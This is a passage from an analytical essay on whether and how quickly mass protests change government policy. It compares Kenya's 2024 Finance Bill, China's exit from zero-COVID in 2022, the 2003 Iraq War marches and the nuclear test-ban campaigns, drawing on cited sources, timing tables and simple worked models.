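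On 11 December, 168 days after refusing the Finance Bill, Ruto signed the Parliament of Kenya's *The Tax Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024), which took effect on 27 December. The law firm ALN's *Analysis of the Tax Changes Introduced by the Tax Laws (Amendment) Act* notes that this act and a companion act on tax procedures brought back some of the Finance Bill's proposals. These included a minimum tax on large multinational companies and a tax on foreign firms that sell to Kenyans online. Neither act brought back the taxes on bread, cars and nappies, which had caused the most anger.

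This was a sensible way to raise money after an uprising. Few Kenyans would march against a minimum tax on multinationals. The government had learned which taxes would provoke protests, and it split up the rest of the package.

Ruto signed the next Finance Bill on 26 June 2025, exactly a year after he refused to sign the 2024 bill. Protests to mark the anniversary had just brought parts of Nairobi to a standstill, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *President Ruto Signs Finance Bill 2025, Appropriations & Supplementary Bills Into Law* (2025). KBC's *President William Ruto signs Finance Bill 2026 into law* (2026) reports that when he signed the 2026 bill, he stressed that it did not raise taxes affecting ordinary citizens. Critics may dispute his description of his own law, but it contrasts with his position two years earlier, when he was defending a tax on bread.

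Police violence continued. The commission linked 57 deaths between December 2024 and December 2025 to violations of the right to life. Most of the violations it documented took place during the unrest of June and July (Agutu, 2025, *57 Killings, 661 complaints*). It counted 15 abductions in the same period, far fewer than in the second half of 2024. By June 2026, a watchdog had counted 127 people killed since 2024, according to AFP's *Kenya police turn out in force on protest anniversary* (2026).

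Families of the dead have waited much longer than the taxpayers. Ruto appointed a compensation panel in August 2025, but a court suspended its work the next month. In December the court ruled the panel unconstitutional and gave the job to the human rights commission, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Kenya*. In June 2026 the government promised about $15 million to almost 2,000 victims of protest-related abuses. Ruto called the money an acknowledgement of harm but not an "admission" of guilt, according to ABC News' *Kenya to pay compensation to almost 2,000 victims of violent protests* (2026). The scheme covers protests from 2017 to 2025, so many of these victims are from earlier years. The commission had by then verified 1,101 of them, 245 in cases concerning the right to life, according to Ogangah's *Remarks by Ms. Claris Ogangah, Chairperson, Kenya National Commission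 on Human Rights* (2026).

Ten days after the announcement, bereaved families marched to parliament. One mother said that only two of the ten families whose children had died near the building in the 2024 protests had received anything, according to ABC News' *Hundreds arrested as Kenyans mark the anniversary of deadly protests in 2024* (2026). Police arrested 355 people in Nairobi and other towns. Mule's *KNCHR Calls for an End to Enforced Disappearances* (2026) reports that the commission later documented 11 new cases from the day of the march in which officers held protesters incommunicado, and found that they had suffered torture or ill-treatment. The authorities have since approved 96.95 million shillings in compensation for a further 157 victims, according to Kihaki's *State approves Sh96.95 M compensation for 157 protest victims*. That averages about 617,000 shillings each, or less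 than $5,000.

By the second anniversary, prosecutors had charged three police officers over protesters' deaths. Jebet (2026) found in *Kenya* that many families want trials more than money.

### Withdrawing a text and giving up an aim

| What to time | Georgia | Kenya |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass protest to announcement | 7 March 2023, to the withdrawal on 9 March: 2 days | 18 June 2024, to Ruto's refusal on 26 June: 8 days |
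| Announcement to binding act | 9 March, to the vote against the bill on 10 March: 1 day | Same day. Ruto returned the bill unsigned. |
| Did it hold a year or more later? | For one year, but not for two. The bill returned after 391 days and became law. | In part. Some measures became law after 168 days, but the most hated taxes did not. |

Georgia's reversal lasted a year and 25 days, so it would pass a one-year test of whether the reversal held. A researcher who checked in March 2024 would have counted it as a fast and lasting success, but the bill returned within a month.

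Georgian Dream brought back nearly the same text because no other measure would have put the same label on the same organisations. Ruto wanted revenue, which he could raise in other ways, so he could give up the worst taxes in the bill for good. Kenyans therefore kept more of what they had won than Georgians did, even though Kenya's government began to undo its concession sooner than Georgia's.

The prospect of trying again also helps to explain why both governments moved so fast. The invented government in the earlier worked example held out until it expected a little over 8 more days of protest. If it sees a 75% chance of passing the same policy next year, and we ignore any loss from the delay, its expected loss from giving up the policy falls from 20 to 5, and its total loss from conceding falls from 25 to 10. Since each day of protest adds a loss of 3, it will now concede if it expects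 more than 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, more days. A government that plans to try again gives in sooner, so a very quick withdrawal can be a sign that it lost little by retreating.

The two nights of protest in March 2023 gave Georgian NGOs and media more than a year without the law. The withdrawal probably also helped Georgia become a candidate for EU membership that December, because the EU would have found it hard to reward a government that had just passed the bill. But after granting candidate status, the EU had one less thing to withhold when the bill came back.

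## China's exit from zero-COVID, 2022

On 7 December 2022, the Chinese government abandoned zero-COVID, its system of mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns, eleven days after protests against it spread across the country. Unlike the new bills that Georgia and Kenya withdrew, zero-COVID had been in place for almost three years, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had personally championed it. The protests were small, and the government had begun to loosen the rules two weeks before the largest ones, so scholars disagree about how much the protests influenced the decision.

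### A policy tied to the party's authority

Under zero-COVID, local authorities sent infected people and their contacts to quarantine centres and locked down neighbourhoods or whole cities when cases appeared. By 2022 they were testing residents every few days. The policy worked for two years. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that mainland China's excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 was among the lowest of 75 places compared. According to Zheng's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, the Communist Party held this up as proof that its system was better than Western democracy. Dropping the policy would therefore deprive the party of an argument for its rule.

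The Omicron variant, which spread much more easily than earlier variants, made the policy far harder to enforce. When it reached Shanghai in March 2022, the city's party secretary, Li Qiang, first tried 48-hour restrictions in individual neighbourhoods. They failed, and under pressure from Beijing he imposed a two-month lockdown on 25 million people, many of whom ran short of food. In May, Xi told senior colleagues to fight any attempt to question the policy. By then the authorities had punished more than 4,000 local officials over outbreaks (Thornton 2023, *The A4 Movement*), so officials had good reason to be too strict rather than too lax.

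### From the first easing to the last

In October 2022, days before a party congress gave Xi Jinping a third term, a lone protester hung banners from a Beijing bridge calling for an end to lockdowns and for Xi to step down. Xi defended zero-COVID at the congress. Two weeks later, workers broke out of a locked-down iPhone factory in Zhengzhou, and some set off to walk home, up to 40 kilometres away.

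On 11 November the government announced twenty measures that shortened quarantine, limited contact tracing and narrowed testing. No senior leader publicly explained the change. Cases were rising, and several cities soon locked down again. In mid-November, hundreds of people in Guangzhou marched and tore down barriers, VOA reported.

On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, killed ten people by the official count. The *Uyghur Times* put the number at 44. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Officials denied it and blamed the residents' weak "self-rescue skills". Crowds marched in Urumqi the next day. At a college in Nanjing, where staff had reportedly removed posters mourning the dead, a student stood holding a blank sheet of A4 paper. A video of her spread online, and on 26 and 27 November crowds in Shanghai,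 Beijing and elsewhere held up blank sheets too.

Thornton reports protests in at least 39 cities and on more than 200 campuses. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2023), a database of protests compiled by an American research and advocacy group, documented 73 events in the late-November movement. CIVICUS Monitor reported crowds of hundreds at Tsinghua University and in Wuhan. The central government did not acknowledge the protests and published no figures for turnout or arrests. For scale, Freedom House counted at least 23,000 participants in all the protests it recorded, on any subject, between June and early December.

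Police traced people through mobile phone data and facial recognition, then called them in for questioning. In early 2023, friends and relatives told reporters that the authorities were still holding dozens of people, many of them young women.

In early December, Xi told the European Council president, Charles Michel, that people, mainly students, were frustrated after three years of COVID. On 7 December the government issued ten measures that ended lockdowns and mass testing and let people with mild infections stay at home. The official notice called this a "further optimization" of existing policy, but Sinocism's *China's Political Discourse December 2022* describes it as a wholesale reversal.

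| What to time | China, 2022 | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger to mass protest | Fire on 24 November, to the protests of 26 November | 2 days |
| Mass protest to announcement | 26 November, to the ten measures on 7 December | 11 days |
| Announcement to binding act | The measures took effect on 7 December | Same day |
| Announcement to open borders | 7 December, to the end of quarantine for arrivals on 8 January 2023 | 32 days |
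| Did it hold a year or more later? | Yes. China did not return to zero-COVID. | |

### Had the leadership already decided?

The protesters cannot have started the retreat from zero-COVID, because the twenty measures came thirteen days before the fire. The most detailed account of what happened inside the government is a Reuters investigation, *How China's new No.2 hastened the end of Xi's zero-COVID policy* (Zhu, Tian and Tham, 2023), based on more than half a dozen unnamed people with knowledge of the discussions. It reports that in late October a member of the party's top committee asked medical experts how many people would die in the worst case and told them to draw up plans for reopening at different speeds. The aim was to reopen gradually from the end of 2022 and declare a return to normal in March 2023. An official who spoke to Zheng described a slower plan, which would have started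 in March and finished before September.

But the plans to reopen were not yet firm. As cases rose in mid-November, Xi ordered officials to carry out zero-COVID "unswervingly", according to two of Reuters' sources. The party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, defended the policy on 15 November. Li Qiang, by then the party's second most senior leader and head of its COVID taskforce, resisted pressure from Xi to slow the reopening. After the protests, Li pushed through a faster and broader exit than planned, which also ended mass testing. Two sources said top leaders had judged the protesters a greater political risk than the virus.

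This is the most direct evidence that the protests mattered, but nobody outside the government can check it, and it makes Li look good. Xu (2023), in *China's Changing COVID-19 Policies*, doubts stories of a struggle between Xi and Li, who are old allies. Xu argues that the protests were too small and scattered to have much influence, and that China's elites had probably agreed to drop zero-COVID long before but waited until the congress was over. That would explain the twenty measures, but it is harder to reconcile with the weeks of hesitation that followed them.

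### Could zero-COVID have lasted?

Infection data are the best reason to think the policy was failing anyway. Goldberg, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China*, fitted a model to official case counts up to 11 November, when testing was still compulsory, and to an online survey of about 48,000 people on 26 December. Before any easing, infections were doubling every 4.7 days. At that rate they would have grown about 46-fold between 11 November and 7 December even if nothing had changed (2^(26/4.7) ≈ 46). After 7 December they doubled every 1.6 days.

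The weeks in between are much less certain because testing had become patchy. The model assumes that the virus spread at least as fast as before. Leung, Lau and colleagues (2023) estimated that each infected person in Beijing was infecting 3.44 others by 18 November, which would mean that the first easing had a large effect (*Estimating the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BF.7 in Beijing*). Goldberg and colleagues object that this estimate relies too heavily on subway passenger numbers. On either view, the virus was spreading quickly before the fire in Urumqi. Mike Ryan, the World Health Organization's emergencies director, drew the same conclusion in December (Reuters, *China's Covid spike not due to lifting of restrictions, WHO director says*).

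Tightening the rules again might not have worked. A study of 101 Chinese outbreaks, *Threshold conditions for curbing COVID-19 with a dynamic zero-case policy*, found that the controls were already close to their maximum strength.

Local governments were also short of money. The leader of a Beijing sub-district with more than 100,000 residents told Reuters that by the second half of 2022 the sub-district could no longer pay testing and security firms. A disease-control official in another large city admitted cutting reported case numbers by up to half. According to Zheng, provincial governments had a combined deficit of over 13 trillion yuan ($1.9 trillion) in the first eleven months of 2022. Transfers from the central government normally cover much of this gap, which was only 12% larger than in the whole of 2021. Stronger evidence of the strain comes from the bank Nomura, which estimated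 that areas producing more than a fifth of China's output were under lockdown in November, over twice the share in October.

Xu points out that the economy had done fairly well under zero-COVID in 2020 and 2021, and that the government rarely drops other policies for hurting growth. Local governments had been running out of money for months, which helps to explain why enforcement was breaking down, but not why the policy ended in the second week of December.

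### What the protests probably changed

Freedom House calls the end of zero-COVID the most consequential concession in its database. It recorded 48 protests against COVID rules in September and October and 89 in November, and the policy ended about a week after the protests peaked. These counts show that pressure was building, but not that leaders acted because of it. The twenty measures may even have added to the November protests by raising hopes that local officials then disappointed.

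Such concessions are rare. Over two years, Freedom House found that a government or company made some kind of concession in response to 218 of 6,400 acts of dissent (3.4%), though it believes it missed many concessions.

The explanations are more compatible than their supporters tend to admit. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that about a million people caught the virus on 7 December alone. Even at the slower growth rate from before the exit, hundreds of millions more would have caught it within a month. Waiting until March would therefore have required much harsher lockdowns, and might have been impossible even with them. The protests made such lockdowns politically dangerous. They probably determined when the exit happened and may have made it more complete, but the controls were already failing. Similar protests in 2021, when the controls still worked, would probably have achieved much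 less.

Protests of a few hundred people each could worry the leadership because open opposition to it was so unusual. Between June and September 2022, only 3% of the protests that Freedom House recorded targeted the central government, compared with 33% for local governments and 64% for companies. In November, people in dozens of cities made the same demand of the central government at once, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to resign. Thornton argues that zero-COVID made these simultaneous protests possible by giving factory workers, students and middle-class city dwellers the same grievance.

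Protests are stronger evidence of widespread anger when protesting is risky, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that anger at a policy is widespread. Where protest is safe and common, a wave of marches might be 80% likely if anger is widespread and 60% likely if it is not. The marches then raise the government's estimate only from 20% to 25%. Where protesters risk prison, the two chances might be 50% and 1%. The same marches then raise the estimate to about 93%, since 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.93.

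China's leaders already knew that people disliked the policy, since censors had spent months deleting complaints about lockdowns. In November they probably learned mainly that many people would now take serious risks to oppose it.

The main demand was also one the party could meet without sharing power. *What Were the True Demands of the “Blank Paper” Protests?*, a 2025 Duke University thesis that draws on conversations with community officials in Wuhan and Shanghai, argues that most protesters wanted practical changes to the rules rather than a new political system. The government changed the rules and, as in Kenya, continued to pursue the protesters.

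### One decision was enough

Xi and a handful of colleagues could end zero-COVID without a vote in parliament, a court ruling or the consent of provincial governments. In Tsebelis's terms, China had very few veto players. The party also controlled the news, so it could present the reversal as a success. In February 2023, Xi declared a "decisive victory" over COVID, and state media called the party's decisions throughout "completely correct".

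The same concentration of power had kept the policy going. After Shanghai, local leaders knew they could lose their jobs for experimenting with milder rules. Even the twenty measures had little effect in many places, because officials could not tell whether Xi meant them. A centralised state can reverse a policy within days once its leader has decided to, but until then it may keep a failing policy longer than a government whose critics can speak openly.

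The speed of China's exit also gave hospitals less time to stock up and clinics less time to vaccinate than a new law would have. A law takes months to pass, but the exit took effect on the day the government announced it.

### An unprepared exit

The oldest people were the least protected. When the controls ended, 76.6% of the more than 36 million Chinese aged 80 or over had received at least one vaccine dose, which left about 8.4 million with none. Only 40% of the age group had received a booster. China used its own vaccines, which worked less well against Omicron, and had not approved foreign mRNA vaccines for its citizens. Hardly anyone had immunity from an earlier infection. Pharmacies ran out of fever medicine, antiviral drugs were scarce, and hospitals and crematoriums were overwhelmed.

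About nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks. The government reported roughly 81,000 COVID deaths in hospitals between 9 December and 30 January. Researchers without access to national death records have tried to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four national estimates.

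| How researchers estimated deaths | Whom and when the estimate covers | Excess deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online searches for mourning and funeral terms | All ages, December to February | 0.71 million |
| Obituaries from academic institutions | City dwellers, December and January | 0.92 million |
| A survey asking about deaths in the family | All ages, December and January | 1.35 million |
| Online searches and obituaries together | People aged 30 and over, December and January | 1.87 million |

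Fung and colleagues rated all four as having a high risk of bias. Much of the spread comes from differences in how many deaths each team expected without the wave, and the highest estimate has an uncertainty range of 0.7 million to 4.4 million. Du and colleagues instead combined infection surveys with death rates by age and vaccination, and estimated 1.41 million COVID deaths, more than half of them among people over 80.

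Local death registers are more reliable but cover few people. In one district of Shanghai, officials registered 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, when about 7,650 would have been normal. The true national death toll is very probably many times the official figure, and seems likely to be around a million or more.

Omicron would have reached most Chinese people eventually, so haste did not cause all of these deaths. Du and colleagues offer a rough guide to how many were avoidable. In early 2022, Omicron killed 1,166 people per million in Hong Kong over its worst 52 days, and 137 per million in Australia. Just under half of Hong Kong's over-60s had received two vaccine doses beforehand, compared with 90% of Australia's. They estimate that mainland China's rate was about 1,000 per million. At Australia's rate, China would have lost roughly 190,000 people. Australia had more effective vaccines and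 a richer health system, so China could hardly have matched its rate, but vaccinating the old first would surely have saved many lives.

The protesters had asked for an end to lockdowns, but the government chose how to end them. Some social media users in China still blamed the protesters for the deaths. A health official told Zheng that March "would have been a better time", because it would have left more time to vaccinate the elderly. By December the virus was probably spreading too fast for the government to wait that long. But China had fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021, and it could have spent the following year reaching the elderly it had missed.

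## The protests against the Iraq War, 2003

On Saturday 15 February 2003, millions of people in about 600 cities marched against the planned invasion of Iraq. The marches were far larger than the protests that helped to end zero-COVID, their demand was simple, and most people in most of Europe agreed with it. The United States and Britain invaded 33 days later, on 20 March.

### Counting the marchers

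Estimates of the worldwide turnout range from 6 million to 16 million. DW's *Global Protests Largest in Decades* (2003) reported between 6 and 11 million the day after the protests. Later that year, Walgrave and Verhulst (2003) counted more than 7 million people in over 300 cities. *February 15, 2003* (Verhulst, 2010) put turnout higher, at between 10 and 15 million in more than 600 cities. *The World Says No to War* (Quaranto, 2014) gives the highest figure, 16 million.

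All these totals depend on local figures that often conflict. Verhulst used whichever number was the most common, the most official or the median. London police estimated at least 750,000 marchers and the organisers nearly two million, so Verhulst's table lists one million. It lists 50,000 for Glasgow, although *Who demonstrated on February 15* (Rudig and Eschle, 2003) gives police estimates as low as 27,000 and organisers' claims of up to 100,000.

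San Francisco's crowd was one of the few that anyone measured. The *San Francisco Chronicle* had it photographed from 2,000 feet, laid a grid over the pictures and judged how full each square was. It estimated about 65,000 people, while the police and organisers had both said 200,000 (*SF Protest Crowd Lower Than Estimated* (2003)). If every city had overestimated by the same proportion, Verhulst's total would fall to between 3 and 5 million. One city is a weak basis for correcting the rest, but the true figure could easily be below 10 million.

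### Who marched

Researchers surveyed marchers in eleven cities in eight countries. They picked out rows of the march at regular intervals and gave postal questionnaires to people spaced along each row. Almost 47% replied. Walgrave and Wagemann (2010) admit in *Methodology of Protest Surveys in Eight Countries* that the method partly failed. The crowds in London, Madrid and much of Berlin were too dense to walk through, and the Italian team mostly interviewed people on trains to Rome.

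The 5,661 responses suggest that the marchers were not the cross-section of society that many newspapers had described. *New Activists or Old Leftists* (Walgrave, Rucht and Van Aelst, 2010) reports that, on average, 65% of them had been through higher education and only 8% were manual workers. Slightly more than half were women. In Britain, 76% placed themselves on the political left and 1% on the right.

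Many right-leaning people opposed the war but did not march. In a January poll of the seven European countries in the survey, 79% of people opposed an American intervention without UN approval. Walgrave and colleagues compared the marchers with the 54% who opposed it completely, and found that the share of right-leaning people was 28 percentage points lower among the marchers. The conservative governments of Spain and Italy therefore faced marchers who mostly would not have voted for them. Tony Blair led a party of the left, so the London march should have worried him more.

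### Why Washington and London went ahead

President George W. Bush said he would not let "a focus group" decide policy. By February he needed no further approval at home, because Congress had authorised the use of force in October 2002. Most Democratic senators voted for the authorisation, though most House Democrats voted against it. Most Americans also supported an invasion, so the protesters had no obvious person or institution to win over that could block it.

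Blair had committed himself long before the march. In March 2002 his foreign policy adviser, David Manning, told him he had assured Bush's national security adviser that Blair "would not budge" in supporting regime change but had to manage the press, parliament and public opinion, according to a leaked document quoted by Common Dreams (2009). The official Iraq Inquiry's *Conclusions* report that on 4 January 2003 Blair judged war likely and thought Britain should fully support the Americans if it came. On 17 January he agreed to send an army division, and on 31 January he told Bush he was "solidly with the President". Backing down in February would have meant publicly abandoning an ally and bringing troops home.

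Blair's officials treated the march as a problem of presentation. Two days beforehand, Blair had chosen a humanitarian theme for a speech that weekend. His communications chief, Alastair Campbell, wrote in his diary that this was meant to "at least give the marchers something to think about". The next day Campbell wrote that Blair "showed no signs of changing tack". The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, 1 February to 7 March 2003* quotes both entries. In the speech, given in Glasgow while the crowds gathered, Blair said unpopularity was sometimes "the price of leadership".

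The organisers had announced the date at a meeting in Florence in November, so governments had three months to prepare. Lindsey German of Britain's Stop the War Coalition recalls that two weeks before the march, organisers began to wonder whether a million people would come, and that the turnout exceeded that, so its size was partly a surprise. But Blair already knew from opinion polls that most voters opposed the war, so he probably learned little from the march beyond how strongly they felt.

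The marches also disrupted very little. They took place on a Saturday, almost all were peaceful, and people went home that evening. The call from Florence set no later date for mass protest before the war, only demonstrations once it had begun. In the earlier worked example, a single day of protest would fall far short of forcing a concession. Threats of further protest would have added little pressure, since the crowds shrank once the fighting started. Ritter (2003) reported 125,000 marchers in New York on the first weekend of the war, about a quarter of the February figure.

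Cortright argues in *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024) that public opposition made Bush hurry. On the eve of the invasion, Bush told the Spanish and Portuguese prime ministers that "public opinion won't get better". But when Bush met Blair in January, American officials were already talking of starting the war around 10 March, so the protests can hardly have brought it forward. They may have made Bush less willing to postpone it.

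### The vote of 18 March

The House of Commons was the one body that might have kept Britain out of the war. Blair had no legal duty to ask its permission, but opposition in his own party made it hard to avoid a vote. On 18 March MPs voted by 396 to 217 to reject an amendment stating that the case for war was not yet established (TheyWorkForYou's *Iraq — Case for war not established* (2003)). They then approved military action by 412 to 149 (TheyWorkForYou's *Iraq — Declaration of War* (2003)). A similar amendment had won 199 votes on 26 February, eleven days after the march, so opposition grew by only 18 votes in three weeks.

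By the time MPs voted, about 45,000 British troops had deployed and three of Blair's ministers had resigned, including the former foreign secretary Robin Cook (RFE/RL, 2003). The Conservatives, the main opposition party, supported the war, although three of their front-bench spokesmen resigned over it, according to RTÉ's *MPs vote with government on Iraq action*.

Conservative support for the war probably decided the result. The amendment would have passed if 90 of the 396 MPs who opposed it had voted the other way, and the Conservatives had more than 160 MPs. If their leaders had opposed the war, Blair would probably have lost, though some Labour rebels might have backed him if his government had been in danger. A defeat would probably not have stopped the invasion, because the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had already said that American forces could invade without Britain.

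### Turnout and government policy

By Verhulst's figures, more than 3.5% of the population marched in Spain and Italy.

| Country | Share of population marching | Government's position before the march |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | 5.7% | For the war |
| Italy | 5% | For the war |
| Ireland | 2.6% | Against war without UN backing |
| Australia | 2.5% | For the war |
| United Kingdom | 1.7% | For the war |
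| United States | 0.8% | For the war |
| Germany | 0.7% | Against the war |
| France | 0.5% | Against the war |

None of these governments had changed sides by 20 March. Nine days after the marches, Spain joined the United States and Britain in proposing a UN resolution to prepare the way for war.

The turnout in Spain and Italy is not a strict exception to the 3.5% rule, because the marchers were not trying to topple their governments. The figures may also be too high, and a single day's march is much easier to join than a long campaign. But Spain shows that a huge, peaceful march with a simple demand and strong public support is not enough to change a policy quickly, even when it is coordinated with marches in hundreds of other cities.

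Turnout was generally higher where the government supported the war. People had more reason to march against a government that disagreed with them, so this pattern does not show that marches make governments more warlike.

### Turkey, the United Nations and the countries that stayed out

The clearest success for opponents of the war came in Turkey. The United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through the country to attack Iraq from the north. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 to allow this, with 19 abstentions, but the motion needed a majority of all MPs present and fell three votes short. Most Turks opposed the war, and tens of thousands protested in Ankara that day. MPs also feared the economic cost and the effect on the Kurds of northern Iraq. The result was so close that any of these pressures could have been decisive.

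The vote took effect at once, but it did not delay the war. The Americans invaded from Kuwait in the south, and Turkey later opened its airspace to them. Cortright says that protest and public opposition kept Turkey out of Bush's "coalition of the willing", but Turkey is on the list of members that Verhulst reproduces. It would be more accurate to say that protest and public opposition helped keep American ground troops out of Turkey.

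Public opposition also affected British diplomacy. In November 2002, the Security Council had given Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm in resolution 1441. Bush agreed to seek a second resolution mainly to help Blair at home. Blair told him he would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes to win over the Commons. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, warned the Americans that British support for war without a resolution was "very low".

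The draft resolution never came close to the nine votes it needed. Mexico and Chile, which the British ambassador called the "pivotal sceptics", wanted clearer tests of whether Iraq was complying, and France and Russia were ready to use their vetoes. Cortright attributes the Council's refusal to public opposition in its member states. That opposition probably made it easier for governments to refuse, but the marches did not create the split, because France, Germany and Russia had already set out their common position on 10 February. Washington and London gave up on the draft and said that Resolution 1441 was justification enough. The Council's refusal made the war less legitimate but could not physically stop it.

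Cortright also says that protest and public opposition kept Germany and Canada out of the war. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had ruled out German participation during his 2002 election campaign, so public opinion surely mattered there, but the February marches came too late to have caused his decision. Protest is more likely to have affected Canada's decision, because its prime minister, Jean Chrétien, announced only on 17 March that Canada would not take part without a new resolution. A march of about 100,000 people in Montreal may have influenced him, though he had long stressed the need for UN approval.

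### Did the movement shape later policy?

| What to time | Iraq | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass protest to announcement | The American and British governments made no concession | |
| Mass protest to invasion | 15 February 2003, to 20 March | 33 days |
| Invasion to first vote in the House of Representatives for a binding withdrawal timetable | March 2003, to March 2007 | 4 years |
| Mass protest to the departure of the last American troops | February 2003, to December 2011 | Almost 9 years |

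Cortright, who helped found the anti-war coalition Win Without War, thinks the movement succeeded in the end. After the invasion, many activists turned to elections and lobbying. The Democrats won Congress in 2006, when Iraq was the most important issue for voters. In 2007 both houses passed a timetable for withdrawal, which Bush vetoed. Barack Obama, who had spoken at an anti-war rally in Chicago in 2002, narrowly beat Hillary Clinton for the Democratic nomination in 2008 with the help of anti-war volunteers. When the last troops left, a White House official phoned Cortright to thank the movement.

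Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas are more pessimistic in *Party in the Street*. They accept that the movement helped the Democrats in 2006 and Obama in 2008, but argue that the protests then collapsed. Cortright replies that activists had moved into conventional politics, where they had more chance of success. Both accounts could be true, since protests can shrink because supporters now expect a politician to achieve their aims.

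It is harder to say what would have happened without the movement. American forces found no weapons of mass destruction, and the occupation went badly. These failures would have turned many voters against the war even if nobody had marched in 2003. Bush responded to his party's defeat in the 2006 midterm elections by sending more troops. The Iraqi government insisted on a full withdrawal, and his administration agreed to a final date in an agreement signed with Iraq in November 2008, before Obama took office. By Cortright's own account, Obama followed the agreement's timetable.

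The movement may well have decided a close nomination contest, so its influence on who became president is easier to defend than its influence on when the troops left. Even on Cortright's reading, the movement took years and two elections to influence policy. The later withdrawal could not meet the marchers' original demand, which was that governments not start the war.

Cortright also sees the movement's influence in August 2013, when Britain and the United States considered air strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons. David Cameron, then prime minister, asked the Commons for support, as Blair had done, and lost by 285 votes to 272. Obama held back after meeting opposition in Congress. Many British MPs were clearly thinking of Iraq, but the false intelligence and the long occupation gave them enough reason to be wary even without the marches.

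## Campaigns against nuclear weapons and nuclear tests

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would stop testing or building nuclear weapons for long unless the other did too, whereas any government could stay out of the Iraq War on its own. Campaigners therefore had to influence both governments, and the Soviet government tolerated almost no independent protest until the late 1980s. After more than five years of organised protest, negotiators in Moscow took ten days in July 1963 to agree on a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The American Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s never won the agreement it asked for, but a different treaty followed five and a half years after its largest march. In Soviet Kazakhstan, most of the tests planned for 1989 were cancelled during a campaign against the test site, which closed two years later.

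### Fallout and the halt of 1958

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), an overview of declassified American documents. Fallout contains strontium-90, which gets into milk and then into children's bones. Some American parents sent their children's baby teeth to be tested for it.

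In November 1957 a new American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), called on all countries to stop testing nuclear weapons immediately. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, wrote its first newspaper advertisement. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how similar groups soon formed around the world.

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop testing nuclear weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower had complained four years earlier that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and his secretary of state now feared the country's "moral isolation". Before offering to stop American tests, Eisenhower arranged for scientists from both sides to work out how to detect secret ones. On 22 August, the day after they finished, he offered to stop for a year if the others did. The United States, the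 Soviet Union and Britain hurried through some last tests that autumn and then stopped, about seven months after the Soviet announcement.

Wittner sees public concern as a key reason for the joint halt to testing, and the documents show that world opinion worried Eisenhower. He also had little to lose, because a halt would preserve the United States' lead in weapons. His scientific advisers had told him that by the end of 1958 the country would be ahead in nearly every size of weapon.

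The halt lasted almost three years, but no treaty made it binding. In late August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It held 31 tests in three months, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. A Gallup poll that July had found the American public in favour of testing by two to one, so American opinion was no barrier to resumption.

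Protest grew again once the tests resumed. On 1 November 1961, women in 60 American cities walked out of their homes and jobs for a day under the name Women Strike for Peace. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) gives the usual estimate of 50,000 strikers, which came from the organisers and which a historian who belonged to the group could not verify. President John F. Kennedy still resumed atmospheric tests the following April.

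### Why inspections blocked a treaty

By January 1962, American, British and Soviet negotiators had met 353 times in Geneva without agreeing on a treaty, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. They disagreed mainly about underground tests. Other countries can detect the debris from a test in the air, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the inspectors would be spies.

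The Americans at first asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. This implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, they would have a 67% chance of checking at least one of five secret tests (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). With the three inspections that the Soviet Union sometimes offered, the chance would be 14% (1 − 0.97⁵ = 0.14). In practice, intelligence would have helped inspectors choose better than at random, so even a few visits might have deterred cheating.

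An American mistake made the dispute worse. After a series of underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union had, which made more inspections seem necessary. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Khrushchev had his own reason to resist inspections. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

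### Ten days in Moscow

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and both leaders mentioned arms control in the letters that ended it. But the talks soon stalled again. In December Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections a year, but the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, insisted that he had said eight to ten. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Dean held the conversations without an interpreter. Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections, and he felt betrayed.

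Cousins helped to repair the damage. He was already going to see Khrushchev on behalf of the Pope, and Kennedy asked him to carry messages. At a six-hour meeting in April 1963, Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding" but said the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a major speech about peace and wrote a draft.

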